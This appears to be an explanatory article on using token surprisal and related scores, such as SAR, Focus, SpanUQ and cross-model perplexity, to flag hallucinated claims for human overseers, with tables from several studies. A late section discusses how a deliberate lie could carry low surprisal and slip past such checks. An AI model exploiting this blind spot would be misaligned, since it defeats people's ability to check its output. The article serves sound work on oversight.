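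Suppose an answer has four one-token words, with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.30. The scores below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | Mean of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Maximum surprisal | $-\ln 0.30$ | 1.20 |
| Lowest pair | $-\ln 0.635$, from 0.97 and 0.30 | 0.45 |

If the third word also had a confidence of 0.30, the lowest-pair score would rise to 1.20, the same as the maximum. The score is therefore highest when two doubtful words are adjacent. If a doubtful word has neighbours with a confidence of 1, the average can't fall below 0.5, so the score can't exceed 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, however improbable the word is. This prevents many false alarms on rare but correct names, but it hides an isolated false year in the same way.

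Snel and Oh's results suggest that this is a real drawback, because a false passage often has one surprising token followed by predictable ones. The false town name from the previous section has four tokens, with surprisals of 8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits. Their average probability is about 0.69, which corresponds to only half a bit, so almost all of the 8 bits that could have alerted an overseer are lost even before the program averages the name with its neighbour.

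### How well the rules detect wrong answers

Qiao and colleagues tested these rules on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They report AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50. When Llama-2-7B answered questions from SQuAD, which come with a passage containing the answer, average surprisal scored 38.8, the least likely token 75.2 and the lowest pair 84.0.

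A score below 50 means the ranking tends to be backwards. Here, a wrong answer had higher average surprisal than a correct one in only 38.8 percent of pairs. Reversing the ranking would give 61.2, but an overseer would need labelled answers to know to reverse it. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, average surprisal from the same model scored 82.5.

The table shows the average over all 16 combinations of model and question set, and the results on 899 longer RAGTruth responses with human labels.

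| Rule | Short answers | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 62.1 | 47.3 |
| Least likely token | 75.2 | 42.8 |
| Least confident word | 80.7 | 37.5 |
| Lowest pair of neighbours | 79.9 | 58.7 |
| Two least confident words anywhere | 82.0 | 43.7 |
| Lowest run of five words | 74.8 | 61.6 |
| Lowest sentence average | 68.7 | 67.1 |

The best rule depends on the length of the response. For short answers, it is the one that uses the two words the model was least confident in, whether or not they are adjacent. For longer responses, rules that average over more text do better, presumably because a long response nearly always contains a few improbable but harmless words. Model size mattered little, as the lowest pair's average score on the short answers stayed between 74 and 76 for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

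Length may explain part of the success on short answers. Qiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer. One of their two similarity measures compares the words and requires a score of at least 0.5. If the reference is "1814", the sentence "The treaty was signed in 1814" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. A longer answer contains more predictable padding, which lowers its average surprisal, but it is also more likely to include an improbable word. If many answers were marked wrong only because they were long, this would push the score for average surprisal below 50 and make the rules based on the least likely word seem better than they are.

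Length affects the lowest-pair score. At a threshold that catches 80 percent of the wrong answers, it falsely flagged 30 percent of the shortest quarter of correct answers and 71 percent of the longest quarter. In another test, Qiao and colleagues paired RAGTruth responses that contained hallucinations with responses of similar length from the same task that did not. The response with the hallucination scored higher in only 52.3 percent of the pairs, barely better than guessing.

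### Whether the lowest pair locates the error

All these results concern whether an answer contains an error, not where the error is. An overseer with a long document probably already knows it contains errors, and wants to know which sentences to check.

Qiao and colleagues ran one test of whether their method locates errors, using the 411 RAGTruth responses that contained hallucinations. In 14.3 percent of these responses, the lowest-scoring pair of words overlapped a passage that annotators had marked. The least likely token did so in only 1.0 percent. With three guesses instead of one, the figures rose to 35.5 percent for pairs and 24.5 percent for tokens. A pair of words covers more text than a token, so it is also more likely to overlap an error by chance.

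The lowest pair can work well. One response said that France "opposed Indian" involvement in the Vietnam War, whereas the source passages said that India opposed American involvement. Those two words were the lowest pair, and the response scored higher than 99.9 percent of comparable ones, although its average surprisal was unremarkable. But the lowest pair touched an error in only one of every seven responses.

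The 1.0 percent figure can be consistent with Snel and Oh's AUROC of 0.8 for the first false token, even though both studies used RAGTruth. If dozens of true tokens in a response are more surprising than the first false one, the most surprising token will rarely be false. Some of these true tokens may come at the start of a response, as in one whose lowest pair was "Based on". Snel and Oh excluded the first token of every response from their comparison of positions because its probabilities differ from those of later tokens whether or not it is false.

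### Giving informative words more weight

Instead of smoothing over neighbouring words, a program can give more weight to words that carry more of the meaning. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies each token's surprisal by how much the sentence changes without it:

$$\text{SAR}(w) = -\log p(w \mid c) \times \big(1 - \text{sim}(x,\, x \setminus w)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the text before the token, $x$ is the sentence, $x \setminus w$ is the sentence with the token removed, and sim is a similarity score from a separate model that represents sentence meanings as lists of numbers. Suppose the similarity is 0.99 after removing "in" and 0.90 after removing "Ghent". A surprisal of 3 bits on "in" then contributes 0.03, and a surprisal of 2 bits on "Ghent" contributes 0.2.

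Focus, the method whose adjustment for rare words came up earlier, combines several corrections:

$$\text{Focus}(w_i) = \mathbb{1}[w_i \in K] \Big( -\log \hat{p}(w_i \mid c) + 2^{\hat{H}_i} + 0.9 \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\, \text{Focus}(w_j) \Big)$$

The first factor is 1 if the token belongs to a set of keywords $K$, which a program selects by word type, and 0 otherwise. The first two terms in the brackets are the token's surprisal and 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, both computed from the adjusted probabilities. The last term carries over scores from earlier tokens. Each weight $a_{ij}$ reflects how strongly the model drew on token $j$ when it processed token $i$, and the weights add up to 1. If "Ukrainian club" has a high score and the model draws on it heavily when processing "Shakhtar Donetsk", that name also gets a high score, despite its low surprisal.

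The entropy term can be much larger than the surprisal. If fifty towns are equally likely, the term is 50, while the surprisal is less than 6 bits. If the next title in a list could be any of twelve equally likely films, the term adds 12 to that title's score, even if all twelve are correct.

Yeh and colleagues tested both methods on their labelled ChatGPT biographies. The table gives the results with Llama3-8B at the threshold that gave the best F1. The last two columns follow from the other figures and the base rate of 15 percent.

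| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Units to check | False units among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 62% | 10% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 29% | 10% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 26% | 7% |

In an average biography of 120 units, an overseer who followed Focus would check 31 units and find 12 of the 18 false ones. An overseer who followed surprisal would have to check 74 to find 13. The improvement doesn't depend much on the scoring model. Across all 17 models, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus and from 0.65 to 0.71 for SAR.

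SAR has few false alarms but misses many errors, especially in names. Removing "Santa" or "Cruz" from the second mention of "Santa Cruz" in a sentence barely changes the similarity score, so both words get little weight even though the name is informative. The weights therefore tend to be too low for multi-word names and for anything repeated in the sentence.

Both methods do worse when errors are rare. In the 54 biographies where fewer than 10 percent of the units were false, every score that Yeh and colleagues tested had a best F1 of around 0.2.

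### How much of Focus is a word filter

Some of Focus's advantage must come from the keyword filter, which gives verbs like "is" a score of zero. Yeh and colleagues didn't test the filter by itself, but their figures for different word classes allow a rough estimate. A program that marked every noun, name and number would catch roughly 62 percent of the false words and also mark about 34 percent of the true ones. If a score has only two values, marked and unmarked, its AUROC is

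$$\frac{1 + \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}{2} \approx \frac{1 + 0.62 - 0.34}{2} = 0.64$$

By this estimate, the filter alone would account for about a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.78. The estimate is based on words, whereas the AUROCs in the table are based on units, and Focus's keywords may not be exactly the nouns, names and numbers. The filter's real share could be larger, because a false unit with several words usually contains at least one noun or number, so the filter probably catches a higher proportion of false units than of false words.

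The mistakes also suggest that the filter matters a great deal. For named entities, Focus misses few errors but raises many false alarms. In the Taral Hicks biography, it highlighted "American" and "A Bronx Tale", which are both correct. For verbs and adverbs, it raises few false alarms but misses many errors. Yeh and colleagues conclude that surprisal plus entropy is a poor basis for telling false names from true ones.

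When Focus passes high scores from earlier words to later ones, it misses a smaller share of the errors towards the end of a sentence, where plain surprisal misses the most. It also raises more false alarms there, because a true detail that follows a false one can inherit the false one's high score.

### Finding whole claims

The methods above start with tokens or words and combine them afterwards. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a program to find each checkable claim and score it as a whole. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", the program should find "Polish physicist", "the Nobel Prize" and "1901", and give a high score only to "1901", since Curie won the physics prize in 1903.

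SpanUQ is a hidden-state probe, so it doesn't use surprisal and, like other probes, needs access to the model's internals. It reads the hidden states from three layers of the model and has up to 32 slots that can each propose the start and end of a passage. It discards the slots it doesn't need and gives each remaining passage an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The passages can overlap, so one word can belong to several claims. Running the probe adds less than 3 percent to the time the model takes to write a response.

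To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues needed labels for about 293,000 passages, and they produced them without checking any facts. A model answered each of 20,000 prompts once at a temperature of 0, which means it always chose the most probable token. It then answered each prompt 20 more times at a temperature of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims, located each one in the text, and judged whether each of the 20 other answers supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is

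$$u = \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{\text{supporting answers} + \text{contradicting answers}}$$

If 12 answers support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 don't mention it, the label is 4 divided by 16, or 0.25. Zhang and colleagues dropped claims that none of the 20 answers supported or contradicted.

The probe found 97 percent of the claims, and 86 percent of the passages it proposed matched a claim, although a fairly loose overlap counted as a match. A standard program for tagging names scored about 40 percent on both measures. An overseer who picks out names and dates by word type would therefore miss many of the claims that need checking.

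The uncertainty scores also predicted the labels well. Their AUROC was 0.91 to 0.94 for the five models tested, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for token entropy averaged over the same passages.

### Whether agreement between samples amounts to truth

These AUROCs measure how well SpanUQ predicts whether a model would contradict itself, not whether a claim is false. To see how closely the two correspond, Zhang and colleagues had five people uninvolved in the research judge 2,000 claims by Qwen3-14B. The annotators had to support every verdict with an outside source.

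| Share of answers that contradict the claim | Claims | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 and above | 169 | 87.6% |

Disagreement between answers is a useful warning, but 22.3 percent of the claims with labels of 0.5 or more were true. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of these true claims and found that the model's answers did conflict on 40 of them. In those cases the model was unsure of the fact, and its main answer happened to be right.

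The opposite mistake, treating a false claim as reliable, is more serious for an overseer. Of the 1,709 claims with labels below 0.5, which count as reliable, 8.6 percent were false, or about 147 claims. The annotators judged about 373 claims false altogether, so about 39 percent of the errors had labels below 0.5. Labels based on agreement between samples can miss errors because a model can repeat the same false claim across samples. Even a probe that predicted the labels perfectly would miss these errors at a threshold of 0.5.

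SpanUQ still performed best when Zhang and colleagues used the human verdicts instead of their own labels. On average, 18.6 of every 100 claims were false. An overseer who checked 20 of the 100 would find about 10 of the false claims by choosing those with the highest SpanUQ scores, between 6 and 7 by using token entropy, and 4 by choosing at random. Token entropy is therefore somewhat useful, even though it hardly predicts the labels. But an overseer can't safely skip the claims that SpanUQ scores lowest, because 6.3 percent of the lowest-scoring 40 percent were false.

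## False statements the model finds unsurprising

In the studies so far, 6 to 11 percent of the details that a score left unmarked were false. A better score might catch some of those errors, but no threshold on surprisal will catch errors the model finds almost entirely unsurprising. The more common such errors are, the less an overseer can rely on the clearance claim.

### Misconceptions in the training text

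Developers first train a language model to predict each next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. This training rewards the model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If most writers repeat an error, the error becomes the most likely continuation.

One example is the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Brain scans show activity throughout the brain, but the figure is so familiar that "10 percent" is easy to predict after "People use only". Writers who debunk the myth have to state it first, so training on their sentences also makes "10" more likely there. The false number could therefore have very low surprisal. A correction would probably contain more surprising words, so highlighting surprising words would draw an overseer to the correction rather than the error.

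*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) lists these "imitative falsehoods", a term from earlier research, among the known causes of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that later stages of training make models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A current chatbot will therefore probably answer a direct question about the brain correctly. The greater risk presumably comes from errors that many texts repeat and few correct, such as a wrong date that websites have copied from one another.

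### What calibration leaves out

Suppose the training text had no errors and the model were perfectly calibrated, so that 99 percent of the claims it gave a probability of 0.99 were true. Among 1,000 such claims, if they were independent, about 10 would be false, usually between 4 and 16. Every claim would have the same surprisal, 0.0145 bits, so ranking them by surprisal would be no better than picking at random for finding the false ones.

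Calibration would still tell the overseer how many errors to expect. If claim $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being true, the expected number of false claims is

$$\sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

The acceptable error rate depends on the job. A rate of 1 percent may be fine for meeting notes, but a legal brief with 100 citations, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, would have only a 37 percent chance of containing no errors.

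Token probabilities are predictions about text, so they can be calibrated even when the text is false. A model is calibrated about the next token if, for example, the tokens it gives a probability of 0.9 are the ones the writer used 90 percent of the time. If nine in ten writers continue "People use only" with "10 percent of their brains", a model that gives this continuation a probability of 0.9 is calibrated, though the claim is false. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated about the next word but mostly produce gibberish.

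Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are also calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, across the questions where the largest group has 70 percent of the answers, that group's answer is right 70 percent of the time. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and maths problems. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

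Nakkiran and colleagues explain why training on tokens could make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on questions where it is right only 60 percent of the time. Moving some probability away from its most probable answer would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that change. The argument holds only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

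These results support the error claim, because they show that a base model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is correct. They support the clearance claim less strongly, because calibration is an average over many questions. A model can be right on 90 percent of the questions where its confidence is 0.9, while its errors on the other 10 percent are all popular misconceptions.

### Why even a calibrated model makes errors

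Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They consider a model that writes without a prompt, and make four assumptions:

- Each training document states at most one fact.
- Everything in the training documents is true.
- Plausible false statements far outnumber true ones.
- Nothing in the training data helps to tell which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

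Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln (6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and there are at least $e^s$ false statements for every true one. The last two terms are tiny when $n$ and $s$ are large. Miscalibration is measured on whole statements. It is zero if, for every probability $p$, the statements to which the model gives probability $p$ have an average probability of $p$ in real text.

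The proof uses a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the facts in a sample appeared only once, then about 20 percent of the facts in future text will be missing from the sample. A calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly that much probability. Since it can't distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and on what day, and most facts of this kind appear in at most one post.

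Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They imagine a test with equal numbers of valid answers and random errors, in which an answer passes as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a set threshold. Leaving aside prompts, their bound is

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{\text{number of valid answers}}{\text{number of possible errors}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

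For birthdays, the middle term is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the training data contains no information about a group of people's birthdays, the model can classify dates as right or wrong no better than chance. Its misclassification rate is then close to one half, and its error rate on those birthdays is close to 1.

These theorems are about how often a model errs, and they don't show that its errors have low surprisal. A guessed birthday can have high surprisal, as the obscure painter's birthplace did. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the year, any date it writes has a surprisal of about 8.5 bits, so highlighting would catch the error. The Kalai results therefore don't refute the clearance claim, and the errors that count against it must come mostly from other sources, such as mistakes in the training text or the training that follows.

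The theorems also have limits. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published books, or about facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, reports simulations that support this trade-off between calibration and hallucination. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once, and giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples worsened calibration and in some cases halved hallucination.

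Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the regularity assumption. If falsehoods also far outnumber truths, this assumption leaves a model almost no chance of stating something both new and true, yet models have made scientific discoveries. They assume instead that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Among these candidates, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each falsehood on average. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models made more correct new predictions when more facts appeared only once in their training data. Overseers working with scientific text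 should therefore expect some of its most surprising claims to be true.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for these errors in open models, using questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

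A model counted as knowing an answer only if all six of its attempts at the question matched the reference exactly. It saw three worked examples before each attempt. In one attempt it took the most probable token at each step, and in the other five it sampled at a temperature of 0.5. By this test, the three base models in *HACK* knew the answers to about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of the questions from other sources.

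The researchers then asked the models the known questions again with a different introduction. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, this was either a child's request for help with a school project or a deliberately misspelled story about two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* added a "realistic" setting with 56 prompts that were more natural, in seven groups that included ordinary requests for help and instructions to stick to verifiable facts. On a sample of these prompts, the base models still got 4 to 11 percent of the known questions wrong. Even a demand for accuracy could cause an error. A Mistral model that had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

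Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (equivalent to its surprisal), the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimized the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of correct answers below it. They used equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, which gave a stricter threshold than the natural mix would have.

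In *HACK*'s realistic setting, 9 to 43 percent of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the range was 10 to 40 percent. Both ranges are percentages of wrong answers to questions the model had earlier answered correctly six times out of six, so they exclude every question the model couldn't answer correctly.

On Natural Questions, 7,108 questions counted as known to the base Mistral model. In the realistic setting, it got about 9 percent of these wrong, or roughly 650. It had failed all six attempts on another 14,689, so errors on known questions were only about 4 percent of its errors. The studies don't report its certainty on the rest. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, about 40 percent of the 650 errors were above the threshold, or about 3 or 4 of every 100 known questions. The equivalent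 figure on TriviaQA is about 1 in 100.

"Certain" can also refer to a moderate probability. In one test of a Mistral base model, the threshold for certainty was a probability of 0.5, or 1 bit of surprisal, and about 20 percent of the errors had a higher probability than that. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20 percent of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9, or at most 0.15 bits.

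Rewording a question will often produce the same wrong answer with the same confidence. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two different groups of prompts overlapped by 41 percent on average, compared with 14 percent for randomly chosen errors.

Many correct answers were below the threshold, even though the model had the relevant knowledge. Simhi and colleagues show this in graphs but give no overall number.

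### What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a high score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other.

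OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained an early sign that reinforcement learning affects calibration. In a figure that Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put about 22,000 factual questions to five open models before and after post-training. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and called an answer confident if this was at least 0.95, which is equivalent to an average surprisal of at most 0.074 bits per token. The table shows percentages calculated from their counts, with the base model first and the post-trained model second.

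| Model | Confident answers that were wrong | Errors that were confident | Correct answers that were not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4%, 25% | 1%, 11% | 80%, 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3%, 26% | 0.4%, 13% | 82%, 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3%, 11% | 0.4%, 5% | 89%, 51% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3%, 11% | 0.6%, 5% | 87%, 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4%, 23% | 1%, 16% | 75%, 30% |

If an overseer left the confident answers unchecked, 3 or 4 percent of those answers would be wrong with the base models, and between 11 and 26 percent with the post-trained models. Checking the answers below the confidence threshold would still find at least 84 percent of all errors. But the overseer would also have to check a third to a half of the correct answers from most of the post-trained models, and a larger share from the base models.

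Part of the change may come from how the models answered. Chat models tend to reply in full sentences, and predictable words like "The answer is" raise the average probability. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training. The exact multiples are uncertain because the counts for the same model differ between their tests. Post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in one test and 924 in another.

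A loss of calibration doesn't necessarily make surprisal worse at ranking answers. If post-training halved every surprisal, the order would stay the same, and an overseer could halve the threshold too. The post-trained models gave two to four times as many confident answers, so a stricter threshold might have left fewer errors among the answers still counted as confident.

Other evidence suggests that the ranking can get worse too. Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors of post-trained models ten times each and found that 68 percent were rigid, meaning the model kept naming the same false answer. They report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 after post-training. Semantic entropy still worked well for the post-trained 70B Llama model on Obeso and colleagues' trivia questions, although their filtering of the questions made that test easier.

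Huang and colleagues blame the way DPO works. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has increased the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the other answer's. The loss for a pair is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training never reaches a point where more confidence stops paying off, even if the model has no knowledge of the fact in question. By contrast, base training and supervised fine-tuning penalize a model for being more confident than the frequencies in its training data justify. When Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on $\Delta$, a Mistral model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes through the training data, compared with 2,409 under ordinary DPO.

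Comparisons of training methods mostly fit this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of one Mistral model and found the DPO version much worse calibrated than the base and supervised versions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on identical data in different ways and found that supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were already overconfident in maths and that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers increased their overconfidence.

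The way developers test models may add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

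An overseer could instead ask the model how confident it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the confidence that post-trained models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities, though the models still tended to be overconfident. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

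### Answers that earlier reasoning has settled

A reasoning model has little uncertainty left by the time it gives its answer. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen3 models reason through multiple-choice questions and decide whether prompts were safe. They sampled 64 responses to each item and recorded the probability of the token that gave the final decision. That probability exceeded 0.99 in 95 to 99.9 percent of responses, whether or not the decision was right. The smallest model got about a third of the multiple-choice questions wrong, so in nearly all of its errors the decision token must have had a surprisal below 0.0145 bits.

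To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different item that had led to another answer. The model switched to that answer in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again assigning it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the final token only repeats the conclusion of the reasoning and doesn't indicate whether the reasoning is sound.

The uncertainty hasn't disappeared, but it now lies in which line of reasoning the model follows. If $r$ stands for a possible line of reasoning, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

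$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 1814 in 60 percent of its attempts to date the Treaty of Ghent and to 1815 in the other 40 percent, and the model then assigns a probability near 1 to whichever year it reached. Across all attempts, the false year, 1815, has a probability of 0.4, or a surprisal of 1.3 bits, but its surprisal is close to zero in each response that states it.

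Sampling many complete responses would recover the uncertainty, but an answer's share of the samples can understate how likely it is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned before answering school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, although it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

Surprisal is harder to look for in the reasoning itself, because the step that settles an answer may be a parenthesis or a comma, as the experiments on forking tokens showed. Several companies also return no token probabilities for their reasoning models. Yaldiz and colleagues instead changed the training so that the final token of a wrong answer became less certain. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 9 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy stayed about the same.

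Ordinary documents can have the same problem. If a report's introduction gives a false date, that date is easy to predict when the conclusion repeats it. A false premise in the user's question can have a similar effect.

### False statements made on purpose

Sometimes the context calls for a false statement. A teacher may ask for wrong options for a quiz, or a novelist for dialogue by a character who believes the Earth is flat. Someone might also instruct the model to mislead the reader. In all these cases, the false statement can be the most likely continuation and so have lower surprisal than the true one.

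By definition, a false statement has low surprisal if the model finds it likely, but the evidence that this applies to deception is indirect. In an experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question made it give a different answer with near certainty. If a model's reasoning settled on a particular lie, that lie would probably also have low surprisal, but this is an inference, because the models in the experiment weren't trying to deceive anyone.

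Instructing a model to lie doesn't guarantee that the lie will have low surprisal. If the model is told to give a wrong date for the Treaty of Ghent, it has many wrong years to choose from, and if it spread its probability evenly over eight of them, the one it wrote would have a surprisal of 3 bits. The lie becomes unsurprising once the context determines which falsehood to tell, for example when the instructions specify it or the model has already told it. A proxy model given the answer without the instructions or the reasoning may still assign the lie high surprisal if it has learned the true date.

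## Reading surprisal over text the model did not write

A language model can score any text, including a news article, a claim typed by a user or another model's answer. In a single pass over the finished text, the model computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This takes far less computation than writing the text would, because the model doesn't generate anything.

Proxy surprisal, the surprisal a model assigns to text it did not write, measures how unlikely the text is under that model rather than how sure the writer was. A local historian's correct date for a village fire can therefore get as high a surprisal as a wrong one, and a model trained before an election may assign higher surprisal to the winner's name than to the loser's.

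### A second model as the reader

A reading model may also have learned a fact that the writing model did not. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model that answered "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941, and a Qwen model that read the answer gave "1942" a low probability.

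They score an answer by its perplexity, which for a longer text is the exponential of its average surprisal. If the answer has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and follows a context $c$, such as a question, then

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the reading model's probability. Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, the reader's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the writer's own entropy.

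The table gives AUROCs for some of the pairs, with perplexity as the score in both columns.

| Questions | Writer | Reader | Writer's own score | Reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-1B | Llama-3-8B | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.85 | 0.74 |

In the two TriviaQA rows, different readers score the same writer's answers. Llama-3-8B detects errors better than the writer's own perplexity does, while Qwen-7B does worse. Llama-3-8B also answered more questions correctly on its own, 67 percent compared with 59 percent for Qwen-7B. But across the MMLU pairs, the reader's accuracy advantage over the writer hardly predicted how well it detected errors.

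Having the reading model write its own answer, then comparing the two answers, detected errors better than surprisal did, but took 10 to 100 times as much computation. Neither approach helps if both models have learned the same misconception, because the reading model then also assigns the false answer a high probability.

### Fact-checking by perplexity

If the reading model lacks the relevant knowledge, an overseer can supply evidence. In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) placed evidence before a claim and computed perplexity over only the claim's tokens. They classified a claim as supported if its perplexity was below a threshold, which they chose using 2 to 50 labelled claims. They added evidence partly because their model, GPT-2, predates COVID-19, the subject of two of their three datasets.

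Their examples, scored without evidence, show why one threshold can't suit every claim. The false claim "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 201, while the true version, with "prevents", had 97, a difference of about 1 bit per token. The true claim that Beyoncé is one of the world's most famous singers had a perplexity of 23, about 2 bits per token below the true claim about washing hands. Subject and wording therefore changed the score about twice as much as truth did here.

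Comparing two versions of the same text avoids much of this problem, but an overseer usually has only one version. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads an original scientific abstract and an altered one, and the version with lower perplexity counts as its choice.

The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model, with a threshold chosen using 50 labelled claims. The first column of results comes from giving every claim the more common label.

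| Claims | Most common label | No evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (altered Wikipedia sentences) | 50.0% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| COVID-19 science | 58.7% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| COVID-19 claims checked by PolitiFact | 77.4% | 72.0% | 72.8% |

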